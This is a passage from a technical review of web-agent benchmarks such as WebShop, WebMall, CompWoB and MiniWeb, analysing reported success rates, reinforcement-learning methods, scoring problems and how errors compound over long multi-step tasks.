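| GPT-4o (2025) | Prompt only | 31.8 | 23.7% | 11 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | Prompt only | 42.5 | 35.9% | 10 |
| Qwen3.5-397B (2026) | Prompt only | 27.6 | 17.2% | 13 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (2026) | Prompt only | 31.6 | 18.0% | 17 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GiGPO (2025) | Reinforcement learning | 86.2 | 75.2% | 44 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, G2PO (2026) | Reinforcement learning | 89.8 | 78.3% | 53 |
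| Qwen2.5-1.5B, *Depth Before Breadth* (2026) | Reinforcement learning | 88.6 | 80.2% | 42 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, *Depth Before Breadth* (2026) | Reinforcement learning | 92.5 | 82.6% | 57 |

The prompted models score much lower on failed tasks than any other agent. The fixed rule always buys the first result, and its wrong purchases average 40 points. GPT-4o's failed tasks average 11, probably because it often bought nothing and scored 0, since it is unlikely to choose worse products than the rule does. If its wrong purchases were about as good as the rule's, it bought nothing in roughly three-quarters of its failures.

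The test conditions make this plausible. Episodes ended after 15 steps, and the prompt included only the two most recent pages and actions, so it could easily leave out a good product the model had seen earlier. *HarnessX* likewise found that early failures were mostly endless searching and paging, and *HiPlan* describes agents that repeatedly pressed buttons that weren't on the page. The low scores therefore seem to result mostly from failing to finish within the limit, and are weak evidence that these models can't recognise the right product.

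GPT-4o's 23.7% comes from a single measurement in 2025. *Progress- and Reliability-Oriented Group Policy Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) and *Depth Before Breadth* also report it, but both took the number from earlier work. The prompted models in the table are all well behind the strongest ones available in late 2026.

### How small models reached 80%

Without training, Qwen2.5-1.5B succeeds on 5.2% of WebShop tasks. GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning, raises this to 56.8%. During training, the model attempts each task eight times, and GRPO compares each attempt with the average of the eight. If three attempts succeed, every action in those three gets the same credit, including any mistakes.

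GiGPO also compares actions taken on the same page. Suppose in one attempt the agent opens the second product on a results page, goes back, opens the first product and buys it successfully. In another, it clicks Next on the same results page and never finds a suitable product. Success is worth 10 points, and each step of delay multiplies the value by 0.95. The three actions on the results page then receive the following credit.

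| Action on the results page | Value | Compared with the average |
|---|---|---|
| Open the first product | $10 \times 0.95 = 9.50$ | +3.48 |
| Open the second product | $10 \times 0.95^3 = 8.57$ | +2.55 |
| Click Next | 0 | -6.02 |

The training now favours the right product only slightly, because the detour also succeeded. With more attempts, the wrong product would usually lead to more failures and its value would fall. GiGPO raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's success rate to 67.4%.

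*Depth Before Breadth* trains the model from the end of the task backwards. The model first practises only the last step or so of a successful episode. Once it can reliably finish from there, training moves the starting point a few steps earlier, until the model can do the whole task. In a second stage, the model starts from the search page and explores its own routes. The full method also gives separate credit in both stages for reaching a promising point and for finishing from it. The first stage alone gave 68.8%, adding the second gave 74.7%, and adding separate credit in both stages gave 80.2%.

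These methods also use a different training reward from Yao and colleagues. GiGPO and *Hierarchy-of-Groups Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) both gave 10 points for full success and 0 for anything else. An agent gains nothing from buying a nearly right product, so it no longer has an incentive to skip the options.

All of this training takes place in one simulated shop. GiGPO's training ran for 150 rounds of 128 episodes, or 19,200 in total. The test instructions differ from the training ones, but the page layout, search engine and scoring program are the same. Yao and colleagues divided their instructions at random and suggested that a split by product category would be a harder test. The method in *Depth Before Breadth* also needs successful examples and a shop it can restart partway through a task, which a live site wouldn't offer.

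A small model can get this far because the procedure is short. *SkillPyramid* found that its reusable strategies helped less in WebShop than in simulated household and science tasks. WebShop's routines are shallow, and success depends mostly on matching a particular product's details. To do well on the test, an agent mostly needs to write good keyword queries and press the buttons that match the instruction.

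### Are the scores comparable?

The papers on reinforcement learning give the size of the published benchmark, over 1.1 million products and 12,000 instructions, but it isn't clear that their agents faced all of it. The released code loads only 1,000 products unless the user edits it. In an example prompt from *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, a search for a men's tuxedo shirt returns a women's pullover among the first ten results, which would be more surprising in a shop of a million products than in one of a thousand.

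The instruction in that prompt also differs from the ones that crowdworkers wrote. It describes a shirt "with color: heather grey, and fit type: youth, and size: 3t", and the product page has buttons with exactly those labels. If all the test instructions were like this, choosing options, the part of the task on which the agents of 2022 did worst, would mostly mean copying words. The human experts had to interpret ordinary sentences, so the 80.2% and the 59.6% may come from rather different tests.

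The precision of a score also depends on the number of test tasks. Yao and colleagues used 500 instructions, which gives a standard error of about 2.2 points for a success rate near 50%. Many tests of prompted agents have used 100, which raises the standard error to 5 points. *THREAD* (2024), which tested a way for a model to split its work into sub-tasks, reports a lead of 1 point, or one purchase, over an earlier method on 100 instructions.

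*Matched-Context Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2026) reports 79.4% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, less than a point below the score in *Depth Before Breadth*. The margin of error in *Depth Before Breadth* comes from testing one trained model three times, which leaves out the variation between training runs, so a repeat could easily reverse the order of these top two results. *Depth Before Breadth* also uses the weaker of GiGPO's two versions for comparison, which makes its lead at 7 billion parameters 9.8 points instead of 7.4.

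### Why do experts fail two tasks in five?

Strict scoring is part of the explanation. When Yao and colleagues accepted synonyms, such as "easy carry" for "lightweight", the experts' attribute score rose from 78.1 to 88.2 and their option score from 56.1 to 66.8. They published only averages for this comparison, so we can't tell how many failures would have become successes. But a correct purchase counts as a failure if the program wrongly marks even one requirement as missing.

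The experts also made real mistakes, since they missed a third of the option credit even under the lenient score. Yao and colleagues blame impatience for many of the weaker participants' failures. One person who needed a stained-glass wall lamp with a bronze finish searched once, opened a lamp, picked a size and bought it, and received a reward of 0.33. Participants earned 70 cents per episode, whatever their score. The best succeeded 69.5% of the time and the worst 10%.

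The search engine caused some failures too. Even a program with access to the reward failed on 12.2% of tasks when it chose from the results of the experts' last queries.

The human baseline comes from paid participants, some of them hurried, whose purchases were marked strictly. A model that beats it may not be better than a careful person shopping for themselves. The scoring problems also affect agents, which makes scores above 80% harder to interpret. Reinforcement learning can teach a model which phrases and titles score well, even when they lead to purchases that a person might not want.

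### Can a program win without browsing?

Chen, Wiseman and Dhingra (2024), in *ChatShop*, examined whether WebShop requires any exploration. They used each instruction as the search query and found that the 50 results included a product worth full reward 86.8% of the time. They then trained a small language model to rank those 50 products by comparing the instruction with each product's text. For a pair in which product 1 earns a higher reward than product 2, the model pays a penalty of

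$$\max(0,\; 1 - (\hat{y}_1 - \hat{y}_2))$$

where $\hat{y}_1$ and $\hat{y}_2$ are the ratings it gives them. The penalty disappears only if it rates the better product at least one point higher.

The ranker found a full-reward product for 78.3% of the development instructions, or about 90% of those for which the search had returned one. Chen and colleagues conclude that WebShop is mainly a test of matching an instruction to a product description, and that the site itself poses little difficulty.

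The comparison with people needs two corrections. First, the ranker didn't have to choose options. Chen and colleagues left this out because they considered it a matter of exact text matching, but options were the hardest part for both people and agents in Yao and colleagues' results. The ranker's 78.3% is therefore not comparable with the experts' 59.6%. Second, the ranker had the text of all 50 products. An agent would need at least 100 actions to collect it, because it would have to open each product and go back. An agent with 15 steps has to decide which few products to open, so the step limit restores some of the need for exploration.

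Still, the audit is good evidence that WebShop tests a narrower skill than its website suggests. Shoppers often don't know exactly what they want when they start, but a WebShop instruction lists every requirement. Chen and colleagues cut each instruction down to a basic product type and let agents ask a simulated shopper up to five questions. The agents could search without limit and then select a product directly. The table shows their average rewards, multiplied by 100.

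| What the agent had | CodeLlama | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full instruction | 64.5 | 76.0 | 80.1 |
| Only the product type | 34.3 | 43.4 | 48.8 |
| The product type, and answers to open questions | – | 40.6 | 49.7 |
| The product type, and comments on products it suggested | – | 40.4 | 51.3 |

Scores dropped by about 30 points without the details, and being able to ask for them barely helped. The agents could choose whether to ask, and the prompt didn't push them to. Each figure comes from 100 sessions, so the differences of a few points between the last three rows could be due to chance.

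The first row also supports the idea that interfaces lowered the prompted models' scores. GPT-4 averaged 80.1 with the full instruction and a simple way to select products, while the newer GPT-4o averaged 31.8 in the 15-step version. GPT-4 did not have to press option buttons, which explains some of the gap, but a product in the wrong colour would still have earned most of the points.

### What the reward leaves out

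A WebShop purchase can earn full reward without being sensible. Every requirement has equal weight, so a vague attribute such as "easy to use" counts as much as the right shoe size. The reward does not depend on customer reviews, delivery times or the seller's reliability. Since the instruction includes a price limit, an agent never has to judge whether a better product is worth more money.

The reward also depends only on the final purchase. *Evaluating Open-Weight E-Commerce Agents with Environment-Grounded Verification* (2026) notes that WebShop has no standard labels for whether each action was correct. An agent that compares ten products before buying one receives the same reward as an agent that buys the same product by luck.

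Several later benchmarks add some of what WebShop lacks. *ShoppingBench* (2025) is a harder test that includes tasks with budgets and vouchers. It reports that agents that viewed product details were more successful on every type of task, though many failures still came from partial mismatches in product attributes. *ShopSimulator* (2026) uses 1.34 million products from the Chinese shopping site Taobao and adds conversations with users and information about their past behaviour. In *EComAgentBench* (2026), an agent has to work out the requirements from the request, the customer's profile and the answers to its own questions.

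### Four shops and a checkout

*WebMall* (Peeters, Steiner and colleagues, 2025) requires an agent to search four shops and remember what it finds, which WebShop never does. Each shop has its own layout, search bar and category list. The 4,421 electronics offers come from real shops, so different sellers describe the same product differently. Steiner and colleagues later used the same four shops to compare ways for agents to access websites.

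The 91 tasks fall into five groups, ranging from finding every offer for a named processor to finding the cheapest offer and paying for it. Search answers must match the correct set of offers exactly, as in Steiner and colleagues' comparison. Agents have 50 steps, and each step is a small action such as clicking or typing into a field.

A later version of the paper includes tests of GPT-5.4 and Qwen 3.6 Plus, run through BrowserGym. In the table, "tree" means the agent read the accessibility tree, and "notes" means it could write down what it found.

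| | GPT-5.4, tree | GPT-5.4, tree and notes | GPT-5.4, screenshots only | Qwen 3.6 Plus, tree and notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find specific products | 69% | 65% | 64% | 69% |
| Find the cheapest offer | 54% | 63% | 37% | 54% |
| Find products from a vague request | 64% | 55% | 36% | 44% |
| Add to cart and check out | 100% | 100% | 79% | 86% |
| Find the cheapest offer and buy it | 62.5% | 75% | 25% | 75% |
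| Steps per task | 25.1 | 23.3 | 31.4 | 27.1 |
| Time per task | 128 s | 165 s | 166 s | 321 s |
| Cost per task | $0.40 | $0.56 | $0.34 | $0.12 |

GPT-5.4 completed every cart and checkout task when it had the accessibility tree, but less than 70% of the tasks in each search group. In Steiner and colleagues' comparison, GPT-5 browsing the same shops completed 67% of checkout tasks and 75% of tasks to find the cheapest offer. The two studies' harnesses may have differed, but the newer model seems to have solved the mechanical steps of buying without getting better at finding the right offer.

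Agents often missed offers. When GPT-5.4 searched for specific products with the tree alone, about 90% of the offers it returned were correct, but it found only 80% of the correct ones. This is a serious weakness for someone comparing prices, because a missed offer might be the cheapest.

Taking notes helped GPT-5.4 find the cheapest offer, which requires remembering prices from different shops, but worsened its results on the other two kinds of search. The gain amounts to one extra task, since each task in the cheapest-offer group is worth 12.5 points. Qwen 3.6 Plus cost about a fifth as much as GPT-5.4 with notes and took nearly twice as long. With only screenshots, Qwen completed almost nothing and used 49 of its 50 steps on average, often repeating a click on an element that was no longer there.

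A high WebShop score is a poor guide to performance on tasks like these, because WebShop trains models on one kind of search in one shop and never requires them to compare offers between sellers or fill in an address. Testing on live shops would be closer to real use, but *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) notes that a failure there could come from the agent or from a site that blocks it or leaves out information.

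*ShopGym* (2026) offers a compromise by converting live shops into self-contained copies that researchers can reset. It generates tasks from each copy's products, menus and policies. Its developers tested agents on 224 tasks in six shops and estimate that each new shop costs about 60 dollars. At that price, researchers could train an agent in some shops and test it in others, which would show whether it had learned to shop or only to use the shops it trained in.

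## Why do agents that pass single steps fail on chains of steps?

The shortest route to the white shades in the WebShop example took five actions, and GPT-5.4 averaged about 25 steps per task in WebMall's four shops. An agent that rarely gets a single step wrong can still make a mistake somewhere in an episode that long, and one uncorrected mistake is often enough to fail the task. The chance of a mistake grows with the number of steps, which explains some of the drop in success. How much it explains depends largely on how researchers measured success on single steps.

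### The arithmetic of a chain

Suppose a task has $n$ steps, all of them have to succeed, and each succeeds with probability $p$ regardless of what happened before. The chance of completing the task is

$$P = p^n$$

An agent with $p = 0.95$ completes 60% of 10-step tasks and 36% of 20-step tasks. An agent with $p = 0.99$ completes 90% and 82%. Both would look nearly perfect on a test of single steps, but the second completes more than twice as many 20-step tasks. To complete 90% of 20-step tasks, an agent would need to succeed on 99.5% of steps. A step can be a click or a whole base task, as long as $p$ and $n$ use the same unit.

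The formula assumes that the agent never repairs a mistake. Suppose instead that it notices a failed step with probability $r$ and tries that step once more. Its success rate per step becomes

$$p' = p + (1-p)\,r\,p$$

The table shows what this does for an agent with $p = 0.9$.

| Steps | Notices no errors | Notices half | Notices 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 94.5% | 98.1% |
| 5 | 59% | 75% | 91% |
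| 10 | 35% | 57% | 83% |
| 20 | 12% | 32% | 68% |

Noticing and retrying half of its errors helps this agent almost as much as making half as many. But a retry only works if the agent can see the mistake and reverse it. This is possible when it opens the wrong menu, but not when it buys the wrong product in WebShop. Retries also use up steps, so they help less under a tight step limit.

Steps are also not independent in practice. The exact formula is

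$$P = p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_n$$

where $p_i$ is the chance that step $i$ succeeds given that all the earlier steps did. Chains do worse than $p^n$ if a step is harder inside a long task than alone, perhaps because the instruction is longer, the page is fuller or the agent has more history to keep track of. Chains do better than $p^n$ if failures cluster. For example, an agent that never fails on half of its sites and succeeds on 80% of steps on the other half averages 90% per step. It completes 100% of 10-step tasks on the easy sites and 11% on the hard ones, for an average of 55% instead of 35%.

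### Joining MiniWoB tasks together

In 2023, Furuta and colleagues built a test of this kind, CompWoB, in the same work that produced HTML-T5++. Each of CompWoB's 50 tasks joins two to eight MiniWoB tasks. The researchers sorted 65 MiniWoB tasks by how well earlier agents had done on them, then built 40 of the joined tasks from easy ones only and the other 10 by pairing an easy task with a medium one. One joined task resembles an online banking login, with checkboxes, a password form and a dialog box to close.

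Phrases such as "and then" link the instructions for the parts, and most tasks stay on one page. Every part has to succeed, so an agent that fails to log in can still go on to write the email but earns nothing. The average episode takes 7.2 steps, compared with 3.6 in MiniWoB, and the instructions are more than four times as long.

Furuta and colleagues tested three prompted agents: RCI, Synapse and AdaPlanner, which writes its plan as a short Python program and revises it after errors. They also tested models that they or others had fine-tuned on single MiniWoB tasks. No agent saw an example of a complete joined task. A second version of the test reversed the wording but kept the required order of actions, as in "Select rJ and click Submit, after clicking on the 'yes' button".

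| Agents | Single tasks | Joined tasks | Joined, reversed wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted agents with GPT-3.5, average | 94.0% | 24.9% | 18.0% |
| RCI with GPT-4 | 94.0% | 56.0% | 43.5% |
| Fine-tuned models, average | 85.4% | 54.8% | 31.0% |
| HTML-T5++ | 95.2% | 61.5% | 34.3% |

Compounding errors can't explain the fall from 94.0% to 24.9%. If each part succeeds 94% of the time, a task with eight parts should still succeed about 61% of the time ($0.94^8 \approx 0.61$). Of the 50 tasks, 30 have two parts and 10 have three. Even if the remaining 10 all had eight, the predicted average would be 82%. For a two-part task to succeed only a quarter of the time, each part would have to fail half the time.

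The same calculation gives at least 62% for the fine-tuned models, not far above the 54.8% they achieved. For HTML-T5++ it gives at least 85%, well above the actual 61.5%. The results with reversed wording depart from the formula even more clearly. The agent has to perform the same actions in the same order, so $p^n$ predicts no change, yet the fine-tuned models lost 24 points.

The prompted agents depended on prompts written for single tasks. *Synapse* used a different prompt for each type of task, such as one for converting a date into the number of clicks needed on a calendar's Prev button. Nobody had written prompts for the joined tasks, so Furuta and colleagues gave *Synapse* the prompt for one of the parts. RCI could receive examples for only the first two parts, even if the task had eight.

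Agents often left out a step. One agent, told to click button ONE, then button TWO, and then select some items, never clicked ONE. Stronger models skipped fewer steps but made more small errors. RCI with GPT-4, for example, looked for a button called "Submit" when the instruction said "submit".

RCI with GPT-4 had more trouble with page changes than with length. Its success rate was 71.5% on the easy two-part tasks, 57.0% on the three-part tasks and 58.4% on those with four to eight parts. On the five tasks that moved to a new page, such as logging in and then forwarding an email, its success rate was only 11.6%, compared with 69.8% for HTML-T5++. This is probably partly because RCI writes its plan at the start, before the later page is available.

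Compounding still had some effect. Across the 50 tasks, the product of the success rates on the parts correlated at 0.69 with actual success, which corresponds to about half of the variation between tasks. Tasks with longer instructions and more deeply nested pages also had lower success rates.

### A verdict for every step

CompWoB's scores don't show which part of a failed task went wrong. MiniWeb, which Pham-Dinh and colleagues published in October 2026, reports a result for each required base task. It has 65 small websites, including shops, a bank and a mail service, that share a fictional city and company. An action on one site can affect another. For example, a payment may produce an email receipt.

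Six annotators wrote 369 tasks, 43 of which involve several sites. They carried out each task and marked where every base task began and ended. One task is to search a map site for coffee, set the minimum rating to 4.0 stars and open a particular café. The agent Fara1.5-4B opened the right café but left the rating filter at "Any", so it failed the filtering step and therefore the whole task. A checker that looked only at the final page could have missed this error.

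Two graders produce the verdicts, a program that inspects the requests the browser sent to the site and a vision-language model that reads both those requests and screenshots. On 120 episodes that people also graded, the model's verdict on the whole task was right 92.2% of the time.

Pham-Dinh and colleagues tested ten open-weight agents, whose models anyone can download. Four appear below, with the share of base tasks each passed. "Files and copying" covers uploads, exports, copying and image editing.

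| | Qwen3.5-9B | Fara1.5-4B | Qwen3.5-4B | UI-TARS-1.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Full tasks** | 54.7% | 53.1% | 40.1% | 25.5% |
| Navigation | 71% | 79% | 55% | 54% |
| Text entry | 55% | 63% | 39% | 47% |
| Choosing options | 60% | 54% | 42% | 25% |
| Forms | 62% | 58% | 37% | 27% |
| Files and copying | 61% | 55% | 32% | 20% |
| Dragging and drawing | 24% | 18% | 12% | 0% |
| Reading and reporting | 60% | 64% | 60% | 26% |

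Every agent did worst on dragging and drawing. Across all ten agents, the pass rate was 12.4%, compared with 38.0% for files and copying, the next weakest group. In 72% of the failures, the agent reached the right slider or signature box but went wrong during the gesture or just after it. This matches ComponentBench, where agents often failed to drag thin borders and small sliders.

The tasks contain only 17 instances of dragging or drawing, so an agent that did both perfectly would complete at most about 5% more tasks. Choosing options matters much more. Agents that were better at it almost always completed more full tasks, while skill at text entry was only weakly related to overall success.

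On tasks with a single base task, the ten agents averaged 62%. The formula then predicts 38% for two base tasks, 24% for three and 15% for four. Pham-Dinh and colleagues found that average success was within 3.8 points of the prediction at every length.

The close match doesn't prove that the steps are independent. The agents differed widely in ability, which by itself would push the average above $p^n$, so an opposite effect may have offset this. A gap of 3.8 points is also small relative to 62% but fairly large relative to 15%. The researchers left out the strongest closed models because of the cost, so the 62% describes small models, not the best agents of 2026.

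### Practising single steps

If chains fail because single steps fail, practising the steps should help a great deal. Pham-Dinh and colleagues tested this with Qwen3.5-4B. They had a language model write short scripts that each carried out one base task with ordinary mouse and keyboard actions, and they kept the recording of a run only if the site's own records confirmed the result. This produced 3,128 recordings at about four cents each. They trained Qwen3.5-4B on these recordings and on variants that joined two recordings or corrected a deliberate mistake. All the training data came from 52 of the sites, and they tested the model on the other 13.

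Practice raised success on single base tasks from 55.3% to 80.3%. According to the formula, success on two-part tasks should have risen from 31% to 64%. But success on the 62 full tasks from the 13 test sites rose only from 38.7% to 39.2%, and it fell on benchmarks outside MiniWeb.

| Set-up for Qwen3.5-4B | Single base tasks | Full MiniWeb tasks | WebArena-Lite | Online-Mind2Web |
|---|---|---|---|---|
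| One agent, no practice | 55.3% | 38.7% | 27.1% | 17.9% |
| One agent, after practice | 80.3% | 39.2% | 20.3% | 8.6% |
| Planner, with an unpractised agent | 54.0% | 45.2% | 30.7% | 21.8% |
| Planner, with a practised agent | 71.5% | 58.1% | 36.4% | 33.9% |

The practised agent had learned to stop too soon. Most of its training episodes had ended after one base task, and it tended to stop after one in longer tasks too. Its median episode length fell from 18 steps to 9 on full tasks, and from 40 to 8 on WebArena-Lite, a smaller version of WebArena.

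Stopping early was only part of the problem. Another version of the agent was trained without the final step of each recording, which declares the task finished. It ran to the 40-action limit in 96% of episodes but completed only 34.4% of full tasks.

The planner was more successful. It was an untrained copy of the same model that could view and scroll the page but not otherwise act on it. It gave the practised agent one short instruction at a time, such as setting a filter, and the agent had up to 15 actions to carry it out. This raised success on full tasks to 58.1%. On tasks with three or more base tasks, success was 33.3%, against 14.5% for the original agent alone.

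Most of the gain on full tasks came from combining the planner with practice. The planner with an unpractised agent was only 6.5 points ahead of the original agent, which could be chance with 62 tasks, and practice alone added almost nothing. Using both added another 12.9 points. The same amount of practice on whole tasks raised the planner's result only to 47.8%, so what the agent practised seems to have mattered as well as how much.

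The model had learned through practice to carry out a step when a short instruction named it and the episode ended there. Full tasks rarely present steps this way, but the planner recreated those conditions inside a longer task. This took about 36 calls to the model per episode instead of 21. On single base tasks, the practised agent scored 80.3% without the planner and 71.5% with it.

### Why the two studies disagree

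CompWoB's prompted agents did far worse than $p^n$ predicts, while MiniWeb's agents matched it, most likely because the two studies obtained $p$ differently. CompWoB's 94.0% came from agents whose prompts were written for those very tasks, so it didn't measure how often GPT-3.5 would do the same thing in the middle of an unfamiliar, longer task. MiniWeb's 62% came from one-step tasks with the same sites, software and style of instruction as the longer ones, so it already included much of the difficulty of finding the right page and control.

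MiniWeb's practice experiment supports this explanation because it reproduced CompWoB's result with a 2026 model. After the agent specialised in single steps, its success on single steps no longer predicted its success on chains.

Other differences may have contributed. CompWoB mostly puts the parts of a task on one page, which makes the page longer and more confusing than any single MiniWoB page. MiniWeb's tasks spread over ordinary sites. The models were also three years apart. Neither study ran the same agents on both benchmarks, so we can't tell how much each difference mattered.

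Tests of longer chains outside the browser also give mixed results. In *APIFlow-Bench* (2026), agents make long sequences of API calls, and each segment of a sequence is also a separate task. GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of the separate segments, which predicts 35% success on chains of 20, but it passed 72.7% of those chains. Part of the difference comes from grading, because a chain's result depends only on the final segment and the earlier checks that later work relies on. Some mistakes in the middle therefore don't affect the result, whereas MiniWeb requires every base task to pass.

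*Beyond pass@1* (2026) argues instead that success falls faster than $p^n$. Its example is Qwen3 30B, which succeeded on 75.8% of short tasks. For tasks about four times as long, the formula predicts $0.758^4 \approx 33\%$, but the model succeeded on 22.2%. However, Qwen3 30B isn't typical of the ten models tested. Their average success rate was 76.3% on short tasks and 50.5% on the longer ones, well above the 34% that the formula predicts. The average then stayed about the same, at 52.1%, on even longer tasks.

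*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, calls independent compounding ($p^n$) a useful null model, not a confirmed law. It also describes an alternative in which long episodes tend to go either well or badly wrong, and researchers can't yet reliably predict which. Using the formula as a null model seems sensible. If an agent completes a chain much less often than $p^n$ predicts, something about the longer task makes its steps harder and is worth investigating. If it succeeds much more often, it may be recovering from errors, its failures may be concentrated in a few places, or the checker may be lenient.

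### After the first mistake

Recovering from errors can greatly change the result, but agents seem to be bad at it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes an analysis of 2,518 episodes in which agents seldom noticed their mistakes, and many never got back on course after the first one. In another set of repeated runs, after an agent made a call that departed from the usual solution, its next call was 22.7 points more likely to depart from it too. That comparison controlled for the model and the task, so harder tasks alone don't explain the difference.

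*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) found that per-step accuracy fell from 0.58 in the first third of an episode to 0.44 in the last third. The first error tended to come about a third of the way through. Later steps may be harder in some tasks, so earlier errors may not explain the whole drop.

Under a strict checker, a single unrepaired mistake fails the task, so a second one does no further damage. Errors that lead to more errors matter because they make repair less likely. For example, an agent that has opened the wrong customer's record may fill in every field correctly and see nothing wrong.

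*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) concludes that catching the first error matters more than making fewer errors. The arithmetic supports this if detection is good. For an agent that succeeds on 90% of steps, catching 90% of its errors and retrying those steps once gives 83% success over 10 steps, while halving its error rate gives only 60%. However, an agent checking its own work may repeat the misunderstanding that caused the error.

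### Easy and hard tiers

Some benchmarks have an easy tier and a hard tier, so the two can be compared using the same agents and software. In *UI-CUBE*, from the automation company UiPath, the simple tasks include using a date picker or a menu. The complex ones include copying data from a spreadsheet into a form and working in imitations of business software such as Salesforce and SAP. People needed an average of 5.6 steps for a simple task and 41.4 for a complex one. Five agents, three of them UiPath's own system with different models, succeeded on 67% to 85% of the simple tasks and 9% to 19% of the complex ones. People succeeded on 97.9% of the simple tasks and 61.2% of the complex ones.

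In *UI-CUBE*, agents reached 68% to 87% of human performance on simple tasks but only 15% to 32% on complex ones. The paper describes this drop as a cliff that exposes basic limits in how agents manage memory and plan, and argues that a difference in scale alone would have left the ratio unchanged. That argument is wrong, because errors compound over steps and shrink the ratio. For example, if a human succeeds on 98% of steps and an agent on 94%, they are almost equal on one step, but over 20 steps they succeed 67% and 29% of the time.

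The sharp drop in success on complex tasks may still be real. A complex task takes people about 7.4 times as many steps as a simple one, so we can model it as a chain of 7.4 simple tasks. The table compares what this model predicts with the results for UiPath's agent using GPT-5 at each screen resolution.

| | Simple tasks | Complex, predicted | Complex, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, 1024×768 | 94.1% | 64% | 17.9% |
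| GPT-5, 1080p | 91.2% | 51% | 28.4% |
| GPT-5, 4K | 69.1% | 7% | 11.9% |
| People | 97.9% | 85% | 61.2% |

At 4K, the agent often misplaced its clicks, and errors on simple actions are enough to explain the poor result. At the lower resolutions, the agent did much worse on complex tasks than their length predicts, so something else must have made them harder.

People also fell short of the prediction, and *UI-CUBE* gives several reasons. The instructions for complex tasks were intricate, the software was unfamiliar, and some sequences had to be completed without a mistake over more than 150 steps. Some tasks also required people to type their answers in JSON, a strict data format in which a misplaced comma can invalidate the answer. Agents are probably better than people at JSON, but the other difficulties apply to them too.

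*WorkArena++* (Boisvert, Thakkar and colleagues, 2024) builds on WorkArena, a set of 33 short tasks on the business platform ServiceNow, such as sorting a list or filling in a form with given values. These tasks form level 1, and *WorkArena++* combines such tasks into 341 workflows. In one workflow, the agent sets up a new employee by finding the right page, creating a user account, opening the catalogue, ordering a laptop and assigning it to that person.

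Each workflow appears twice, for a total of 682 tasks. At level 2, the agent receives the steps in a message. In one expenses task, the steps are to open a particular list, filter it by a given code, and delete entries with duplicate descriptions, keeping one of each. At level 3, the message only asks the agent to complete the task. A ticket on the screen refers to an article in the company's knowledge base, which the agent has to find and follow. The work is the same at both levels, but the goal is stated at a higher level in level 3.

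Many of the workflows also need more than a sequence of simple actions. The largest group, 156 workflows, requires reasoning about data, such as choosing the investments with the highest return within a budget. Another 52 are impossible, perhaps because the instruction refers to a form field that doesn't exist, and the agent has to recognise this.

*UI-CUBE* gives the original results for GPT-4o, which were 42.7% at level 1, 3% at level 2 and 0% at level 3, compared with 93.9% for people. Level 3 should show how much worse an agent does when it has to work out the steps itself, but GPT-4o scored only 3% at level 2, so its score could hardly fall further.

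### Has the gap narrowed?

Lù and Reddy ran newer models on levels 1 and 2 in 2026. We can use their results to ask how many level-1 tasks, joined together, would produce each model's level-2 score. If the success rates are $S_1$ and $S_2$, that number is

$$k = \frac{\ln S_2}{\ln S_1}$$

| Model | Level 1 | Level 2 | $k$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | 42.7% | 3% | 4.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 33.3% | 2.2% | 3.5 |
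| Qwen3.5-9B, fine-tuned by Lù and Reddy | 51.5% | 9.7% | 3.5 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 57.0% | 18.9% | 3.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 58.5% | 21.1% | 2.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 79.7% | 41.6% | 3.9 |

For every model, a level-2 task is about as hard as three or four level-1 tasks in a row. That length is plausible for workflows like setting up a new employee, and it suggests that better single-step performance explains most of the improvement since 2024. This is only a rough check because the tasks vary in length, many involve reasoning that level 1 doesn't test, and Gemini 3 Pro's score on the 185 level-2 tasks has a standard error of about 3.6 points.

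The gap between the levels has hardly changed in points, but it has narrowed relative to level-1 success. GPT-4o lost about 40 points between the levels and kept only 7% of its level-1 success rate, while Gemini 3 Pro lost 38 points and kept 52%. If $k$ is 4, the gap in points is widest when level-1 success is about 63% and becomes small only when single steps are almost always right. At 95%, it would still be about 14 points. An agent would need about 97.4% at level 1 to complete 90% of level-2 tasks. Gemini 3 Pro is no longer among the strongest models, so the best agents of late 2026 have probably reduced the gap further.

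In at least one test of office work, the best agent now completes almost all tasks. According to *WorkBench Revisited* (2026), the best agent completed 43% of tasks in 2024, and Claude Fable 5 completed 97.7% in 2026. Nine models completed more than 80%. These agents don't work through a browser, so they avoid many of the grounding errors that affect web agents.

The gap can return when tasks get longer. *SkillHorizon* (2026) tested five models in seven simulated business settings and increased the work in each task about sixteenfold. At the largest workload, no model succeeded on more than 20% of the finance tasks, and none completed any research or factory tasks. In logistics, Grok completed 83.3% of the tasks and the other four models completed none.

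The benchmark also records the share of smaller goals that agents reach within each task. If small, independent errors were accumulating, this share would stay high while the number of fully correct tasks fell. For Gemini on field-service tasks, full success fell from 96.7% to zero, and the share of smaller goals reached fell from 98.6% to 4.6%. Gemini left most of the work undone or did it wrongly, rather than missing one checkbox in an otherwise correct form.

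## When a long task fails, was the fault in deciding or in acting?

An agent can fail a long task by choosing a wrong step, such as opening an unsuitable product, or by carrying out the right step badly, such as clicking just beside a button. The first is a fault in deciding and the second is a fault in acting. They need different remedies, since better reasoning can help an agent that picks the wrong shoes but not one that can't operate a date picker.

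Researchers have used two methods to tell errors in deciding from errors in acting. Some replace one part of the agent with a perfect substitute, called an oracle, and measure how much the success rate rises. Others search the records of failed episodes for the step where things first went wrong.

A simple model helps in reading the substitution experiments. Suppose an agent makes the right decisions throughout a share $d$ of its episodes and carries out its decisions correctly in a share $a$. If the two are independent, its success rate is

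$$P = d \times a$$

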